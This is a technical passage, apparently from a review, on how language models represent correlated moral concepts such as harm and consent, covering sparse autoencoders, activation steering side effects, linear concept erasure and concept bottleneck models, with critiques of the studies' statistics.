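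Yu and colleagues tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. They measured separation as roughly how far, in standard deviations, one group's scores would have to move to match the other group's. For the seven models without instruction training, it ranged from 0.16 to 0.71. The overlap is large, although they call the foundations "highly separable". They also report how often a post labelled with a foundation scores higher than a comparison post, which would be 50% by chance. The median was 61% for authority, the most separable foundation, and 56% for loyalty, the least. These figures come from the layer with the greatest separation in each case, so the typical layer separates the posts less well.

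This test compares moral posts with other posts, so it doesn't show how well a model separates one foundation from another. Yu and colleagues test that separately by contrasting the foundations in pairs. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, sanctity and authority were 0.82 standard deviations apart, but loyalty and authority were only 0.07 apart. Loyalty and authority were never more than 0.27 apart in any of the 14 models. In 12 of the 14, fairness was closer to authority than to care, although moral foundations theory groups it with care.

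A "loyalty" score that distinguishes disloyalty from bad manners may still be almost useless to a supervisor who needs to distinguish disloyalty from disobedience. Yu and colleagues suggest that training models to comply with requests brings fairness, loyalty and authority closer together. That may explain why the three are so close in several instruction-trained models, but loyalty and authority were also close in the models without that training.

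#### Steering as a further test

Yu and colleagues also tested whether the directions affect the models' answers. They added each foundation's direction to the activations and measured the model's score for that foundation on a moral questionnaire. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score rose roughly in proportion to the amount added. However, they chose the layer where the score responded most strongly in the expected way, which makes a positive result more likely. They also report the effect only on the matching foundation, so this result doesn't show whether adding the "care" direction also changes the fairness score.

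A further experiment measured effects outside the questionnaire. The researchers used the direction for care minus authority and predicted, from research on people, that answers would move towards concern for others and away from tradition and conformity. Across six measures of values and 14 models, the answers moved as predicted in 64 of 84 cases (76%). This is weaker evidence than it seems, because two of the six measures combine several values and overlap with the other four.

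Steering was expected to make political views more liberal, but it did so in only 4 of the 14 models. Yu and colleagues nevertheless write in the main text that steering produced the expected shift in ideology. The value results suggest that steering along a moral direction can also change related values, as it perhaps should if those values are connected in people. Yu and colleagues checked only the sign of each change against human research, so it is unclear whether the changes were the right size.

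### One harm or many foundations

Yu and colleagues argue that the separable directions they found support theories with several moral foundations over theories, such as Kurt Gray's, that trace moral judgement to perceived harm. How far each result can support such a claim depends on the contrast used to obtain it.

| Result | What the researchers subtracted | What this does to shared moral content | What they compared it with |
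|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues: morality distorts grammar ratings | Bad acts from good acts | Keeps what makes acts good or bad | Human ratings of the same sentences |
| Reblitz-Richardson: average cosine of 0.26 | A neutral partner from each moral sentence | Keeps it | A theory's grouping and six non-moral concepts |
| Yu and colleagues: separable in 14 models | Norm violations from each foundation | Removes general disapproval, keeps what sets moral wrongs apart | Human labels on Reddit posts |
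| Yu and colleagues: loyalty close to authority | One foundation from another | Removes it | Human labels on Reddit posts |
| Yu and colleagues: steering moves other values | Authority from care | Removes it | Predictions from research on people |

The result for 14 models does not show which theory is right. If Gray is right, moral wrongs differ from bad manners mainly because people see harm in the wrongs. All five directions could then be largely the same harm direction, and each would still separate its posts from the comparison posts.

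Contrasts between foundations are more relevant, and the results are mixed. Care and sanctity are usually distinct, while fairness, loyalty and authority are closer together. But the separation may only reflect differences in subject matter, which Gray's theory allows for. For example, sentences about betrayal involve teams and countries, while sentences about sanctity involve bodies and food.

Reblitz-Richardson's cosine of 0.26 fits either theory for the same reason. The common part might be harm, wrongness in general or strong emotion, and the separate parts might be moral foundations or topics. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would need people to rate each sentence for harm and wrongness. Researchers could then test whether the common part follows the harm ratings, and whether the loyalty score still helps to predict wrongness once harm is known. Even a clear result would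 be about a model trained on people's writing, and what people write may differ from how they judge. Yu and colleagues say in their appendix that the distances between foundations are not a direct test of the theory.

### The missing measurement of consent

None of these three studies measures consent, so none shows whether a model relates agreement to harm as people do. The nearest evidence comes from models' answers. Sommers found that people can think a lie about the nature of an act undermines consent more than a lie about something that matters more to the person deceived. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) tested eight models for this pattern, and seven showed it, which would happen by chance about 3.5% of the time. The models had therefore picked up something of the public's concept of consent. But answers alone don't reveal whether a model has a separate direction for consent,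 or whether that direction also represents harm.

Researchers could extend the methods described here to consent. In the shift case, they would write minimal pairs that change only the employee's request, and others that change only the loss of pay. They would compute the two directions from these pairs and check each against people's ratings of new stories. They would then rewrite the agreement in a further set of stories and compare the change in the model's harm score with the change in people's harm ratings. The model's score would be wrong if it fell much less or much more than people's ratings.

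## Separating and steering correlated concepts inside a model

A supervisor who can read a model's harm score may also want to change it, for example to make the model more cautious about harm without affecting how it treats consent. This requires a feature inside the model that affects the harm score and little else. Sparse autoencoders are meant to find such features, but they are trained on ordinary activations, in which harm and consent tend to vary together.

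### Why a narrow autoencoder blends correlated concepts

If an SAE has fewer features than the model has concepts, some concepts will have no feature of their own. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, found that parts of a missing concept then end up in the features for other concepts that are correlated with it. Their simplest case has one SAE feature and two artificial concepts, A and B, whose directions are at right angles. The feature mainly represents A, but what else it contains depends on when B occurs:

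| Relation between A and B | Chance of B with A | Chance of B without A | What the feature represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | A |
| B occurs only with A | 0.2 | 0 | A plus some B |
| Positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | A plus some B, or only A if a strong penalty keeps features inactive |
| Negatively correlated | 0.1 | 0.2 | A minus some B, whatever the penalty |

The cause is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the original activations and the SAE's version of them. Suppose that 30 of 100 inputs contain A alone, 10 contain A and B, and 60 contain neither. A feature that points exactly along A reconstructs the first 30 perfectly but misses B in the next 10, so the average loss is 0.10. If the feature tilts towards B by an angle θ, and we ignore any constant offsets, the average loss becomes

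0.3 sin²θ + 0.1(1 − sin 2θ).

When θ is small, the first term grows with the square of θ while the second shrinks in proportion to θ, so a slight tilt always reduces the loss. The loss is lowest, at about 0.07, when the tilt is 17 degrees and the feature contains 0.3 units of B for each unit of A.

Agreement and harm are negatively correlated, so a lone harm feature would probably represent harm minus some agreement. This is the same kind of mixture as the score H + 0.5 × (1 − C), but here the SAE creates it, even if the model stores the two concepts separately.

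A wider SAE helps separate correlated features. When Chanin and colleagues gave their SAE two features instead of one, it recovered A and B exactly, whether the correlation was positive or negative. They then trained SAEs with between 128 and 65,536 features on a small language model, Gemma-2-2B. They added 64 features to each SAE, continued training, and measured how much further the old features moved along the new ones than would be expected for random directions. If the old features had contained nothing that belonged to the new ones, they should not have moved along them. The movement was much smaller in wide SAEs but never reached zero. Some of the remaining movement may be ordinary drift, since training could shift features more along meaningful directions than along random ones.

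A drawback of wide SAEs is that a general feature may stop responding where a more specific one exists, which researchers call absorption. For example, a feature for American cities may stay inactive for New York because New York has its own feature. Theft always involves a lack of consent, so an SAE with a "theft" feature might have a "no consent" feature that is inactive during thefts. A supervisor who monitored only the "no consent" feature would miss those thefts.

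### Finding four known concepts

Mueller and colleagues tested how well different methods separate concepts in two small language models, Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-70M. They generated 382,459 training sentences, controlling the voice, tense, sentiment and domain of each. For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and about science. They made positive sentiment and science increasingly correlated in the training data, then tested each method on 1,007 sentences in which the concepts were uncorrelated.

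They scored each method with MCC, the average correlation between each concept and its best-matching feature. Probes' scores held steady until the correlation in the training data reached about 0.5, and they beat the SAEs' scores at correlations of up to 0.9. The results were similar when they correlated the past tense with the passive voice. Agreement and harm, correlated at −0.6, would be slightly outside the range in which probes held steady. A supervisor who has labels should probably still use probes, but train them on extra cases in which agreement and harm are both high or both low.

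Sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from the differences between pairs of texts, performed consistently even when the correlation between the two concepts was 1. This may be because the training data still contained examples of one concept without the other. When the researchers tied positive sentiment to science, they still sampled sentiment evenly in the other domains, so the training data would have included some positive sentences about other subjects.

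The SAE features looked well separated by these correlational measures. Most carried information about only one concept, although each concept was spread over several features. A probe generally needed about ten features to come close to its best performance. Moral concepts can split in the same way. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Yu and colleagues found that the features related to care fell into separate groups for physical suffering and emotional distress. From the correlational results, Mueller and colleagues predicted that steering a single feature might fail to move its own concept but would have little effect on the others.

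### Steering one feature at a time

The prediction was wrong. Mueller and colleagues set the best feature for each concept to five times its highest value in the training data, and used probes on the model's last layer to measure how every concept changed. The intended concept changed as expected, but so did many unrelated ones. They summarized this with a selectivity score:

selectivity = |change in the target| / sum of |changes in the other concepts|.

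The average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84 across three types of SAE, two models and two levels of correlation. A value below 1 means the side effects add up to more than the intended effect. Even the most selective feature scored above 1 in only 2 of the 12 tests.

A score can be low even when every side effect is smaller than the intended effect. The four concepts have 11 possible values in total (such as "past" or "science"), and the denominator adds up the changes in seven to nine of these. At a selectivity of 0.25, the average side effect is about half as large as the intended effect. Measuring more concepts would lower the score further, so scores from studies with different lists of concepts are not comparable.

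Correlated training data does not seem to be the main cause of the side effects. When the researchers raised the correlation from 0.1 to 0.9, average selectivity rose in four of the six comparisons. Steering strength may matter more, since five times the highest training value is far outside the model's normal range.

The researchers also checked whether the effects of two features interact, by steering both at once and comparing the result with the sum of the two separate effects. The match was almost exact, with an R² of 0.98 to 1.00. For the sparse shift autoencoders, this was almost guaranteed, because the researchers steered at the last layer and measured the effects there with linear probes. The other SAEs acted on a middle layer, so their result is more informative.

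Steering effects can add perfectly without being selective. Suppose that steering a consent feature raises the consent reading by 6 and lowers the harm reading by 2, while steering a harm feature raises harm by 5 and lowers consent by 1. Steering both then raises consent by 5 and harm by 3, as addition predicts, although each feature changes both readings. If the effects are also proportional to steering strength, a supervisor can use additivity to cancel the side effect on consent. Steering the harm feature at full strength and the consent feature at a sixth of its original strength would leave consent unchanged and raise harm by about 4.7.

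Side effects are common in larger models too. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, steered three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and had another model score the answers for 67 behaviours, such as thoroughness and refusal. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs they tested showed a significant side effect. A single pattern, a shift between elaborate and terse answers, accounted for about 64% of the variation. Two behaviours can therefore appear linked when steering has mainly changed how much the model elaborates.

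### What removing an overlap costs

Let h and c be the directions for harm and consent, each of length 1, with a cosine of −0.6. Adding h to the activations raises the harm reading by 1 and changes the consent reading by h · c = −0.6. A common remedy is to remove the consent component from h:

h − (h · c)c = h + 0.6c.

The new vector has length √(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8. Adding it leaves the consent reading unchanged but raises the harm reading by only 0.64. To raise harm by a full unit, the supervisor has to lengthen the vector to 0.8 / 0.64 = 1.25, which changes the activations 25% more than the original vector did.

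No linear method can avoid a drawback of this kind. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) prove in *Hidden, Not Deleted* that a linear map that preserves one direction and deletes another must stretch some activations by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the cosine between the two directions. This minimum is 1.25 when the cosine is −0.6 and more than 2 when it is −0.88, the value that badly chosen texts produced in the previous section's example.

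If two features have exactly opposite directions, deleting one direction also deletes the other. In small networks with two such features, deleting one feature's direction more than doubled the error on the other. Nearly opposite directions also arose without being imposed, in 5% of training runs when the two features occurred independently and in 48% when Samanta and colleagues did most to stop them occurring together. However, this intervention also changed how often each feature occurred. "Theft" and "the owner consented" never occur together, so a network with limited space might well store them in nearly opposite directions.

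Whether to remove the consent component from h depends on what "harm" means and on which concept affects which. If people count overriding someone's wishes as a harm in itself, removing that component deletes part of the meaning. In the running example, harm means things like lost pay, and it doesn't affect agreement, so the component should be removed. But the consent direction c should keep its harm component, because changing agreement from no to yes lowers the probability of a harm verdict by 0.6, and adding c lowers the harm reading by the same amount.

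The cosine between two vectors is the same in both directions, so a supervisor can't use it to tell which vector to change. Ong and colleagues found that in 18–26% of the pairs of behaviours that affected each other, the two effects had opposite signs. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made answers disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made them less thorough. Cosines and related measures of similarity explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects.

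Removing the overlap may not stop the side effect. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) reports that steering still produced an unintended behaviour at rates of up to 80% after that behaviour's direction was removed from the steering vector at every layer. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026), the vectors for five traits, including autonomy and persistence, were already nearly at right angles, but steering one trait still changed others. Later layers compute with the altered activations, so two separate changes can lead to the same behaviour.

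Making directions independent can still improve matters when a supervisor steers two traits at once. Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, wanted a model that was warm but not sycophantic, as a therapist should be. The table gives the scores for Llama 2 7B Chat:

| Steering | Sycophancy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 61.5 |
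| Less sycophancy | 46.0 | 26.5 |
| More warmth | 84.5 | 66.0 |
| Both, by ordinary addition | 51.5 | 30.0 |
| Both, with independent coordinates | 51.5 | 42.0 |

Their method describes the activations in coordinates where moving along one trait's direction leaves the other trait's coordinate unchanged. When it converts back, it still adds the two original directions to the activations, so the gain must come from adding them in better proportions. Warmth remained well below its starting value, which Ogasawara and colleagues attribute partly to a real connection between the traits. This is plausible because people may find a blunter reply less warm. But without human ratings of warmth and sycophancy in the same replies, we can't tell how much of the drop is an error.

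Sometimes a supervisor wants to erase a concept altogether, as when an employer wants to screen CVs without using gender. Because gender and profession are correlated, erasing gender can also remove information about profession. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) addresses this with a projection that stops any linear classifier from detecting gender but preserves the covariance between the activations and profession. The paper also proves that preserving this covariance makes no difference to the predictions if somebody afterwards retrains a linear classifier without regularization (a penalty on large weights). The projection has an advantage when the rest of the model stays fixed, as it usually does in steering.

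Even after a concept is perfectly erased, it can sometimes be recovered. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) proves that if a concept and a task are dependent, a representation that is independent of the concept but still useful for the task must reveal the concept to someone who knows the task's answer. The whitened harm score from earlier is a simpler case. It was uncorrelated with agreement overall, but among harmful cases it was 2.0 when the person had agreed and 0.5 when they had not, so anyone who knew that a case was harmful could tell from the score whether the person had agreed.

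### Predicting side effects from a graph of values

If some side effects are correct, a supervisor needs to know which ones to expect. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?*, tried to predict them from a causal graph of a model's own values. They gave questionnaires on 17 values, including achievement, empathy and resilience, to two small models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama3-8B-IT. They amplified 25 SAE features one at a time and, for each feature, had each model answer under 101 role settings (100 invented people and one blank), which produced 2,525 sets of scores per model.

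They then applied the Peter-Clark algorithm, which starts with a link between every pair of values. It deletes a link if the two values are independent when some of the others are held constant, then adds arrowheads where the remaining pattern determines their direction. If the graph has a path of arrows from achievement to resilience, steering achievement should also change resilience.

Kang and colleagues tested the graphs with 25 new roles and different questions. They compared them with a reference graph meant to represent Schwartz's theory of human values. The table shows how often values changed, depending on whether each graph predicted a change:

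| Steering | Learned graph: change predicted | Learned graph: no change predicted | Reference graph: change predicted | Reference graph: no change predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, role prompts | 69% | 56% | 51% | 60% |
| Gemma, SAE features | 57% | 51% | 43% | 53% |
| Llama, role prompts | 57% | 47% | 45% | 50% |
| Llama, SAE features | 74% | 46% | 49% | 55% |

The learned graphs helped, but by 13 percentage points or less in three of the four tests. The measure also doesn't account for whether a value rose or fell. The arrows are doubtful because the algorithm normally assumes that no unlisted cause affects two of the values, and a role that specifies somebody's job and personality type could easily affect several at once.

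The reference graph did worse than having no graph, since the values it marked as likely to change did so less often than the others. Kang and colleagues conclude that the models' values are structured differently from people's. But no people answered the questionnaire, and the reference graph was drawn by the language model GPT-4o, which was told to use Schwartz's theory and common sense. Schwartz's theory arranges values roughly in a circle, where neighbouring values share a motivation and opposite ones tend to conflict, but it doesn't specify which value causes which. The 17 values also include anxiety disorder and social cynicism, which are not among Schwartz's basic values, so GPT-4o must have supplied many of the arrows itself. The experiment therefore supports only the weaker conclusion that GPT-4o's guesses predict the side effects badly.

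A graph learned from a model predicts what the model will do, including its mistakes, but doesn't show a supervisor which behaviors are mistakes. If steering a model's harm concept reliably changed its consent score, a good graph of that model would include an arrow from harm to consent, even if no such influence existed in people.

### Testing side effects against human judgements

A supervisor can turn the earlier targets for the shift case into a measure of error. When steering raises the agreement score from 0 to 10, the harm score should fall by 6 and the unfairness score by 4, and the error is the sum of the model's departures from these targets:

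error = |change in harm − (−6)| + |change in unfairness − (−4)|.

Four imaginary models show why selectivity can't replace this comparison:

| Model's response to more agreement | Change in harm | Change in unfairness | Selectivity | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No side effects | 0 | 0 | Unlimited | 10 |
| Same as people | −6 | −4 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Exaggerated | −9 | −6 | 0.67 | 5 |
| Wrong direction | +6 | +4 | 1.0 | 20 |

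The model with no side effects has the best possible selectivity, even though it rates an action as equally harmful whether or not the person agreed. Selectivity also doesn't depend on sign, so the model that matches people and the one that responds in the wrong direction get the same score. When the supervisor steers harm instead, the targets for agreement and unfairness are zero, so the most selective model is the best.

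Questionnaires can't supply these targets, because their correlations are calculated across different people. For example, *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) gives a correlation of 0.61 between care and fairness scores in a Norwegian sample, but this doesn't imply that raising a model's care score by 1 should raise its fairness score by 0.61.

The probes that measure the side effects also need checking. If a harm probe partly detects a lack of consent, steering consent will change its reading even when the model's treatment of harm hasn't changed. Mueller and colleagues trained their measuring probes on data in which the concepts were uncorrelated, and a supervisor could do the same with matched pairs of stories. Having people rate the steered model's answers would be slower but would avoid the problem.

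Steering in a random direction shows how much scores move when no concept is targeted. Ong and colleagues found that random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 on a four-point scale, while a typical significant side effect was 0.20 to 0.25. Prompting the model with a plain written instruction is a harder baseline to beat. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), no activation-steering method had a stronger effect than prompting without also causing more side effects. The side effects included worse language quality and damage to other abilities, which would be errors whatever people think about harm and consent.

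If two judgements influence each other, the target also depends on how long the steering lasts. In the earlier example of harm and wrongness, raising only the first impression of harm had no lasting effect, while holding harm 2 points above its usual level eventually raised wrongness by 1. Researchers often steer a model at every step of its answer, which is closer to holding harm high. The matching human experiment would therefore need a fact that keeps the harm high throughout the story, and would ask people about wrongness only after they had time to settle on a verdict.

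## Building and correcting a concept bottleneck whose concepts are entangled

Steering an ordinary model requires first finding the concepts inside it. A concept bottleneck model avoids that search because its designers choose the concepts. But in the original design, correcting one concept leaves the concepts entangled with it unchanged, even when they should change too.

### Three ways to train a bottleneck

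A bottleneck has one part that predicts the concepts from the input and another that predicts the final answer from the concepts. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training them. In an "independent" bottleneck, the answer part learns from the true concept labels. In a "sequential" one, it learns from the concept part's predictions, including the mistakes. A "joint" bottleneck trains both parts together on the loss

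L = answer error + λ × concept error.

If λ is small, the concept values can drift away from their labels whenever that improves the answer.

On knee x-rays, all three versions graded arthritis about as well as an ordinary network. On pictures of 200 bird species, the joint bottleneck misclassified 20%, the other two 24% each, and an ordinary network 17.5%.

Koh and colleagues simulated corrections by replacing predicted concepts with their true values. Correcting two of the ten x-ray findings lowered the typical grading error from above 0.4 to about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 3. The independent bottleneck did slightly worse than the others without corrections but best when all ten findings were corrected, presumably because the part that predicts the grade from the concepts had been trained on true values.

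One joint model, trained with a λ of 0.01, became slightly less accurate when it received the true concepts, because its concept values had drifted too far from what their names meant. For less clear reasons, corrections also helped less when the researchers simplified the answer part to a single linear layer, although the model's accuracy before correction was similar. Good concept predictions and good answers therefore don't guarantee that corrections will work, so a supervisor has to test corrections directly.

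### Leakage

Suppose a bottleneck has only two concepts, "has fur" and "has a tail", and has to tell cats from dogs. Nearly all cats and dogs have both, so this should be impossible. But if the fur value is 0.97 for cats and 0.93 for dogs, the part of the model that predicts the answer can separate them perfectly, even though both values mean "yes, it has fur". This extra information in the fur value is called leakage, and it can make explanations misleading. For example, Marconato and colleagues describe a "red" concept that also activates for a few blue objects, so the model explains accepting a blue object by saying that it is red.

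Researchers measure leakage with mutual information, I(A; B), the number of bits by which learning A reduces the uncertainty about B. Let M be the machine's value for concept A. According to the definitions in Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, M leaks information about another concept B if

I(M; B) > I(A; B),

and about the final answer Y if I(M; Y) > I(A; Y).

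The right-hand side matters when concepts are entangled. In the shift data, the true harm verdict carries 0.28 bits of information about agreement, so a perfect harm score also carries 0.28 bits, none of which is leakage. The mixed score H + 0.5 × (1 − C) has a different value for each combination of harm and agreement, so it reveals the full 1 bit of information about agreement. Subtracting the 0.28 bits leaves 0.72 bits of leakage.

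Marconato and colleagues define leakage as how much the concept values help predict a label that should be unrelated to them. In their example, a machine learns to record the shape and size of a white figure from pictures where the figure is always in the centre. In the test pictures, the figure is near the top right or bottom left corner, and each picture is labelled by corner. If the shape and size values predict the label better than chance, they must contain information about position.

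This definition assumes that the factors behind the label don't affect the named concepts. That is true of position and shape, but agreement affects harm. If the label were the agreement, a perfect harm score would still help predict it after someone randomized the agreement. The measured leakage would be 0.28 bits, even though the true leakage would be zero.

Marconato and colleagues also claim that zero leakage means that the concept values contain no information about position. This does not follow. Their argument uses the data-processing inequality, which states that processing cannot create information. Let G be the position. The label Y is related to the concept values M only through G, so the inequality gives

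I(M; Y) ≤ I(M; G).

The paper states this inequality backwards, as I(M; Y) ≥ I(M; G), in both the preprint and the journal version. Suppose the figure is equally likely to be in any of the four corners, the label records whether it is at the top or the bottom, and the "shape" value records whether it is on the left or the right. The value doesn't help predict the label, so the measured leakage is zero, even though the value contains one bit of information about position. The leakage would be detected if the label distinguished left from right.

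They also prove that the leakage is zero if the values contain no information about position. But a supervisor who finds no leakage from a consent score on one task can't assume that the score contains only consent.

### Correcting an estimate and asking "what if"

Suppose a bottleneck reads a short note about the Saturday shift that gives no clue to the observer's verdicts on agreement, harm and unfairness, so it outputs 0.5 for each. The supervisor then learns one of the verdicts and corrects that value. The table shows what happens to the other two estimates.

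The last two columns differ only when the supervisor corrects harm. A verdict of "harmless" is evidence that the employee agreed, but forcing that verdict, do(H=0), does not affect agreement in this example.

| Correction | Separate outputs | Treated as evidence | Treated as an intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement set to yes | Harm 0.5, unfairness 0.5 | Harm 0.2, unfairness 0.3 | Harm 0.2, unfairness 0.3 |
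| Harm set to no | Agreement 0.5, unfairness 0.5 | Agreement 0.8, unfairness 0.38 | Agreement 0.5, unfairness 0.5 |

Fixing a wrong estimate calls for the "evidence" column, and a "what if" question for the "intervention" column.

Koh and colleagues illustrate the difference with an example in which swelling is a good sign of arthritis but doesn't cause it. Making a patient's knee swell would not give them arthritis. But if the model has missed swelling that is really there, correcting that value should still raise the predicted arthritis grade.

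Treating corrections as evidence also requires less knowledge. The answers in the "evidence" column are the same for these 100 cases whether agreement affects harm or harm affects agreement. A supervisor who only wants to fix mistakes therefore needs enough labelled cases to estimate how often the verdicts occur together, but doesn't need to know which verdict affects which.

However, the figure of 0.2 applies only when the input contains no other evidence about harm. If the note also showed that the employee couldn't pay the rent, the harm estimate should stay high even after the supervisor corrects the agreement. The strength of the link between two concepts must therefore depend on the input.

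### Learning a covariance between concepts

*Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) adds these links by predicting the concepts jointly. The model represents each concept's probability p as a logit, log(p / (1 − p)), and treats the logits as normally distributed. For each input, one part of the model predicts the mean logit for every concept, and another predicts a covariance matrix that describes how the logits vary together.

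*Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), which adds a covariance to an existing bottleneck without retraining it from scratch, sets out what happens after a correction. The model sets the logit of the corrected concept, works out the distribution of the other logits given that value, and samples yes-or-no values for the remaining concepts. For one correction to agreement, the average harm logit becomes

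old harm logit + (covariance of harm and agreement / variance of agreement) × (change in the agreement logit).

Suppose the agreement and harm logits have equal variances, a correlation of −0.6 and averages of zero. A "yes" has an infinite logit, so researchers often replace it with a high but finite value, the 95th percentile of the model's predictions for that concept. If that is a probability of 0.95, the agreement logit rises to 2.94 and the average harm logit falls to −1.77, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.15. If the 95th percentile is 0.99, the harm probability is only 0.06. The size of the update depends partly on an arbitrary choice of replacement value, so a supervisor should compare it with labelled cases.

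A covariance doesn't indicate which concept causes the other, so correcting harm also changes agreement. This is right when the correction is treated as evidence, but wrong when someone asks about do(H=0), which sets harm to 0 and should leave agreement unchanged, so the model can't answer "what if" questions.

During training, a penalty on the inverse of the covariance matrix removes links between concepts that the data don't clearly support. A zero in the inverse means that two concepts are unrelated once the others are known. The penalty would suit the running example, where harm and unfairness are correlated only through agreement.

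In a stochastic bottleneck, the part that predicts the answer receives sampled values of 0 or 1 instead of probabilities. It could not use the difference between a fur probability of 0.97 and one of 0.93 on any single sample, although averaging over many samples might still convey a little of that information.

The covariance describes what remains uncertain after the model has processed the input. If the model is confidently wrong about both agreement and harm, correcting one may barely change the other. Correcting one helps fix the other only if the learned covariance reflects the model's tendency to get both wrong together.

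### Learning which concept affects which

*Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues, 2025) arranges the concepts in a causal graph instead. The model calculates each concept as a weighted sum of its direct causes, with weights that depend on the input, and works down the graph until it reaches the final answer. Correcting a concept changes only the concepts downstream of it.

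To build the graph, a standard algorithm first finds which concepts are linked. Ordinary data often don't determine the direction of a link, so a language model with access to relevant documents then chooses a direction or removes the link. The model answers each question ten times, and its most frequent answer is used.

De Felice and colleagues compared the accuracy of several models. Asia, Alarm and Hailfinder are simulated datasets about lung disease, patient monitoring and severe weather. The last two columns show accuracy after the researchers removed some of the concepts.

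| Model | Birds | Chest x-rays | Hailfinder | Asia, fewer concepts | Alarm, fewer concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 60.3% | 80.0% | 72.0% | 71.0% | 62.8% |
| Original bottleneck (linear) | 56.8% | 76.6% | 72.2% | 56.0% | 52.7% |
| Stochastic bottleneck | 59.9% | 78.4% | 73.4% | 61.8% | 53.5% |
| Causally reliable bottleneck | 58.1% | 80.5% | 74.1% | 70.8% | 60.5% |

The causal version kept most of its accuracy when concepts were missing, but its graph is probably not the reason. The causal version also passes on unnamed information from the input through the weights. A model with no causal graph that stores a long list of numbers for each concept did about as well, with 69.7% and 61.8%.

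Accuracy is also a poor check on the graph. The causal model was about as accurate with the learned graphs as with the true ones, but the learned graphs had 1 wrong link for Asia (whose true graph has 8 links), 7 for the protein-signalling dataset Sachs (17 links), and 22 for Hailfinder (66 links). The language model had reduced the errors from 17 to 7 on Sachs but made no difference on Hailfinder. It may also have had an advantage, since these published networks could have been in its training data. Psychologists have evidence that harm and wrongness influence each other, so a language model could not find a single correct arrow between them in the literature, and the graph could not represent a loop anyway.

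De Felice and colleagues describe correcting a concept to its true value as a special case of an intervention. In the running example, their method would give the right result for the first row of the table above. But after harm is corrected to "no", it would leave the agreement at 0.5, which is the wrong response to a mistaken estimate. Their test could not reveal this problem, because they corrected concepts from the top of the graph downwards and measured accuracy on the concepts below. The causal model improved with fewer corrections than the other models, but the test favours a method that passes corrections only downwards.

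The graph is more useful for "what if" questions. De Felice and colleagues invented a hiring rule for photographs of celebrities, in which a biased manager counts only attractive applicants as "qualified". They then intervened to hold "qualified" constant, which should stop attractiveness from affecting the hiring decision. The remaining effect was zero in the causal model, 14.8 percentage points in the stochastic bottleneck, and 11.8 and 21.9 points in two versions of the original bottleneck, where every concept feeds directly into the decision.

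A model with a correct graph and well-calibrated probabilities could in principle support one operation for correcting a mistake and another for making a hypothetical change. The supervisor would then have to specify which they meant.

### The case for leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that researchers should stop trying to eliminate leakage, because lists of concepts are usually incomplete. If nobody has labelled "has scales", a model that can use only the labelled concepts will recognize reptiles poorly. To be accurate, it must get the missing information some other way.

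One such route is a residual, a set of unnamed values that the model passes to the answer part alongside the concepts. Using bird pictures and 22 of the usual 112 concepts, Espinosa Zarlenga compared a bottleneck with 500 such values to an independent bottleneck with none. The model with the residual identified 73.3% of the birds correctly and the other identified 47.6%, though they predicted the concepts almost equally well.

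On this view, leakage is "benign" if it meets two conditions. The first, sufficiency, is that the residual contains everything in the input that is relevant to the answer and missing from the named concepts. The second, localisation, is that a concept's contribution to the answer is found only in the value that a correction overwrites.

Some leaky models barely respond to corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga addresses this by adding a term to the training loss that measures the error in the final answer after every named concept has been set to its true value. This term is often called the endpoint loss because it measures error only at the end of a series of corrections. With it, several models that had not responded to corrections began to do so.

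Espinosa Zarlenga also disputes the claim that leaky models are harder to interpret, based on a comparison of the five most heavily weighted values for each species in the two models. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, nearly as many as in two independent bottlenecks trained from different random starting points (4.5). Without the endpoint loss, the overlap was only 2.0.

This comparison is less reassuring than it looks, because the 500 unnamed values can have a large combined effect even if their individual weights are small. On at least a quarter of all pictures, the model with the residual must have been right where the model without it was wrong, and a supervisor can't tell why from the named concepts.

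Missing concepts also explain only part of the accuracy gap. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, cut the bird concepts to 22 in the same way and found that a simple linear classifier could identify 84.9% of the birds from the true concept values. A stochastic bottleneck using its own predicted values identified 49.0%, so most of its errors came from mispredicted concepts. A residual lets the model bypass these mistakes, which improves accuracy but makes it harder for the supervisor to notice that a concept needs correcting.

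Espinosa Zarlenga still has a strong argument against banning leakage outright, because a supervisor who insists on a pure bottleneck may get a model too inaccurate to use. In the shift case, a list with only agreement, harm and unfairness would leave out whether the employee could afford the loss, which might matter to a decision about compensation.

#### Letting corrections reach the residual

Marcou and colleagues combine a residual with a stochastic bottleneck. Their model learns a single covariance across the named concepts and 20 unnamed values, so correcting a concept also updates any unnamed value that varies with it. Like the original stochastic bottleneck, it treats corrections as evidence.

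On the reduced bird data, the model was 68.2% accurate without corrections, compared with 49.0% for the stochastic bottleneck and 64.8% for an ordinary network. With all 22 concepts corrected, its accuracy rose above 90%. Without the endpoint loss, a model with a large residual (500 unnamed values) hardly changed its answers, however many concepts the researchers corrected.

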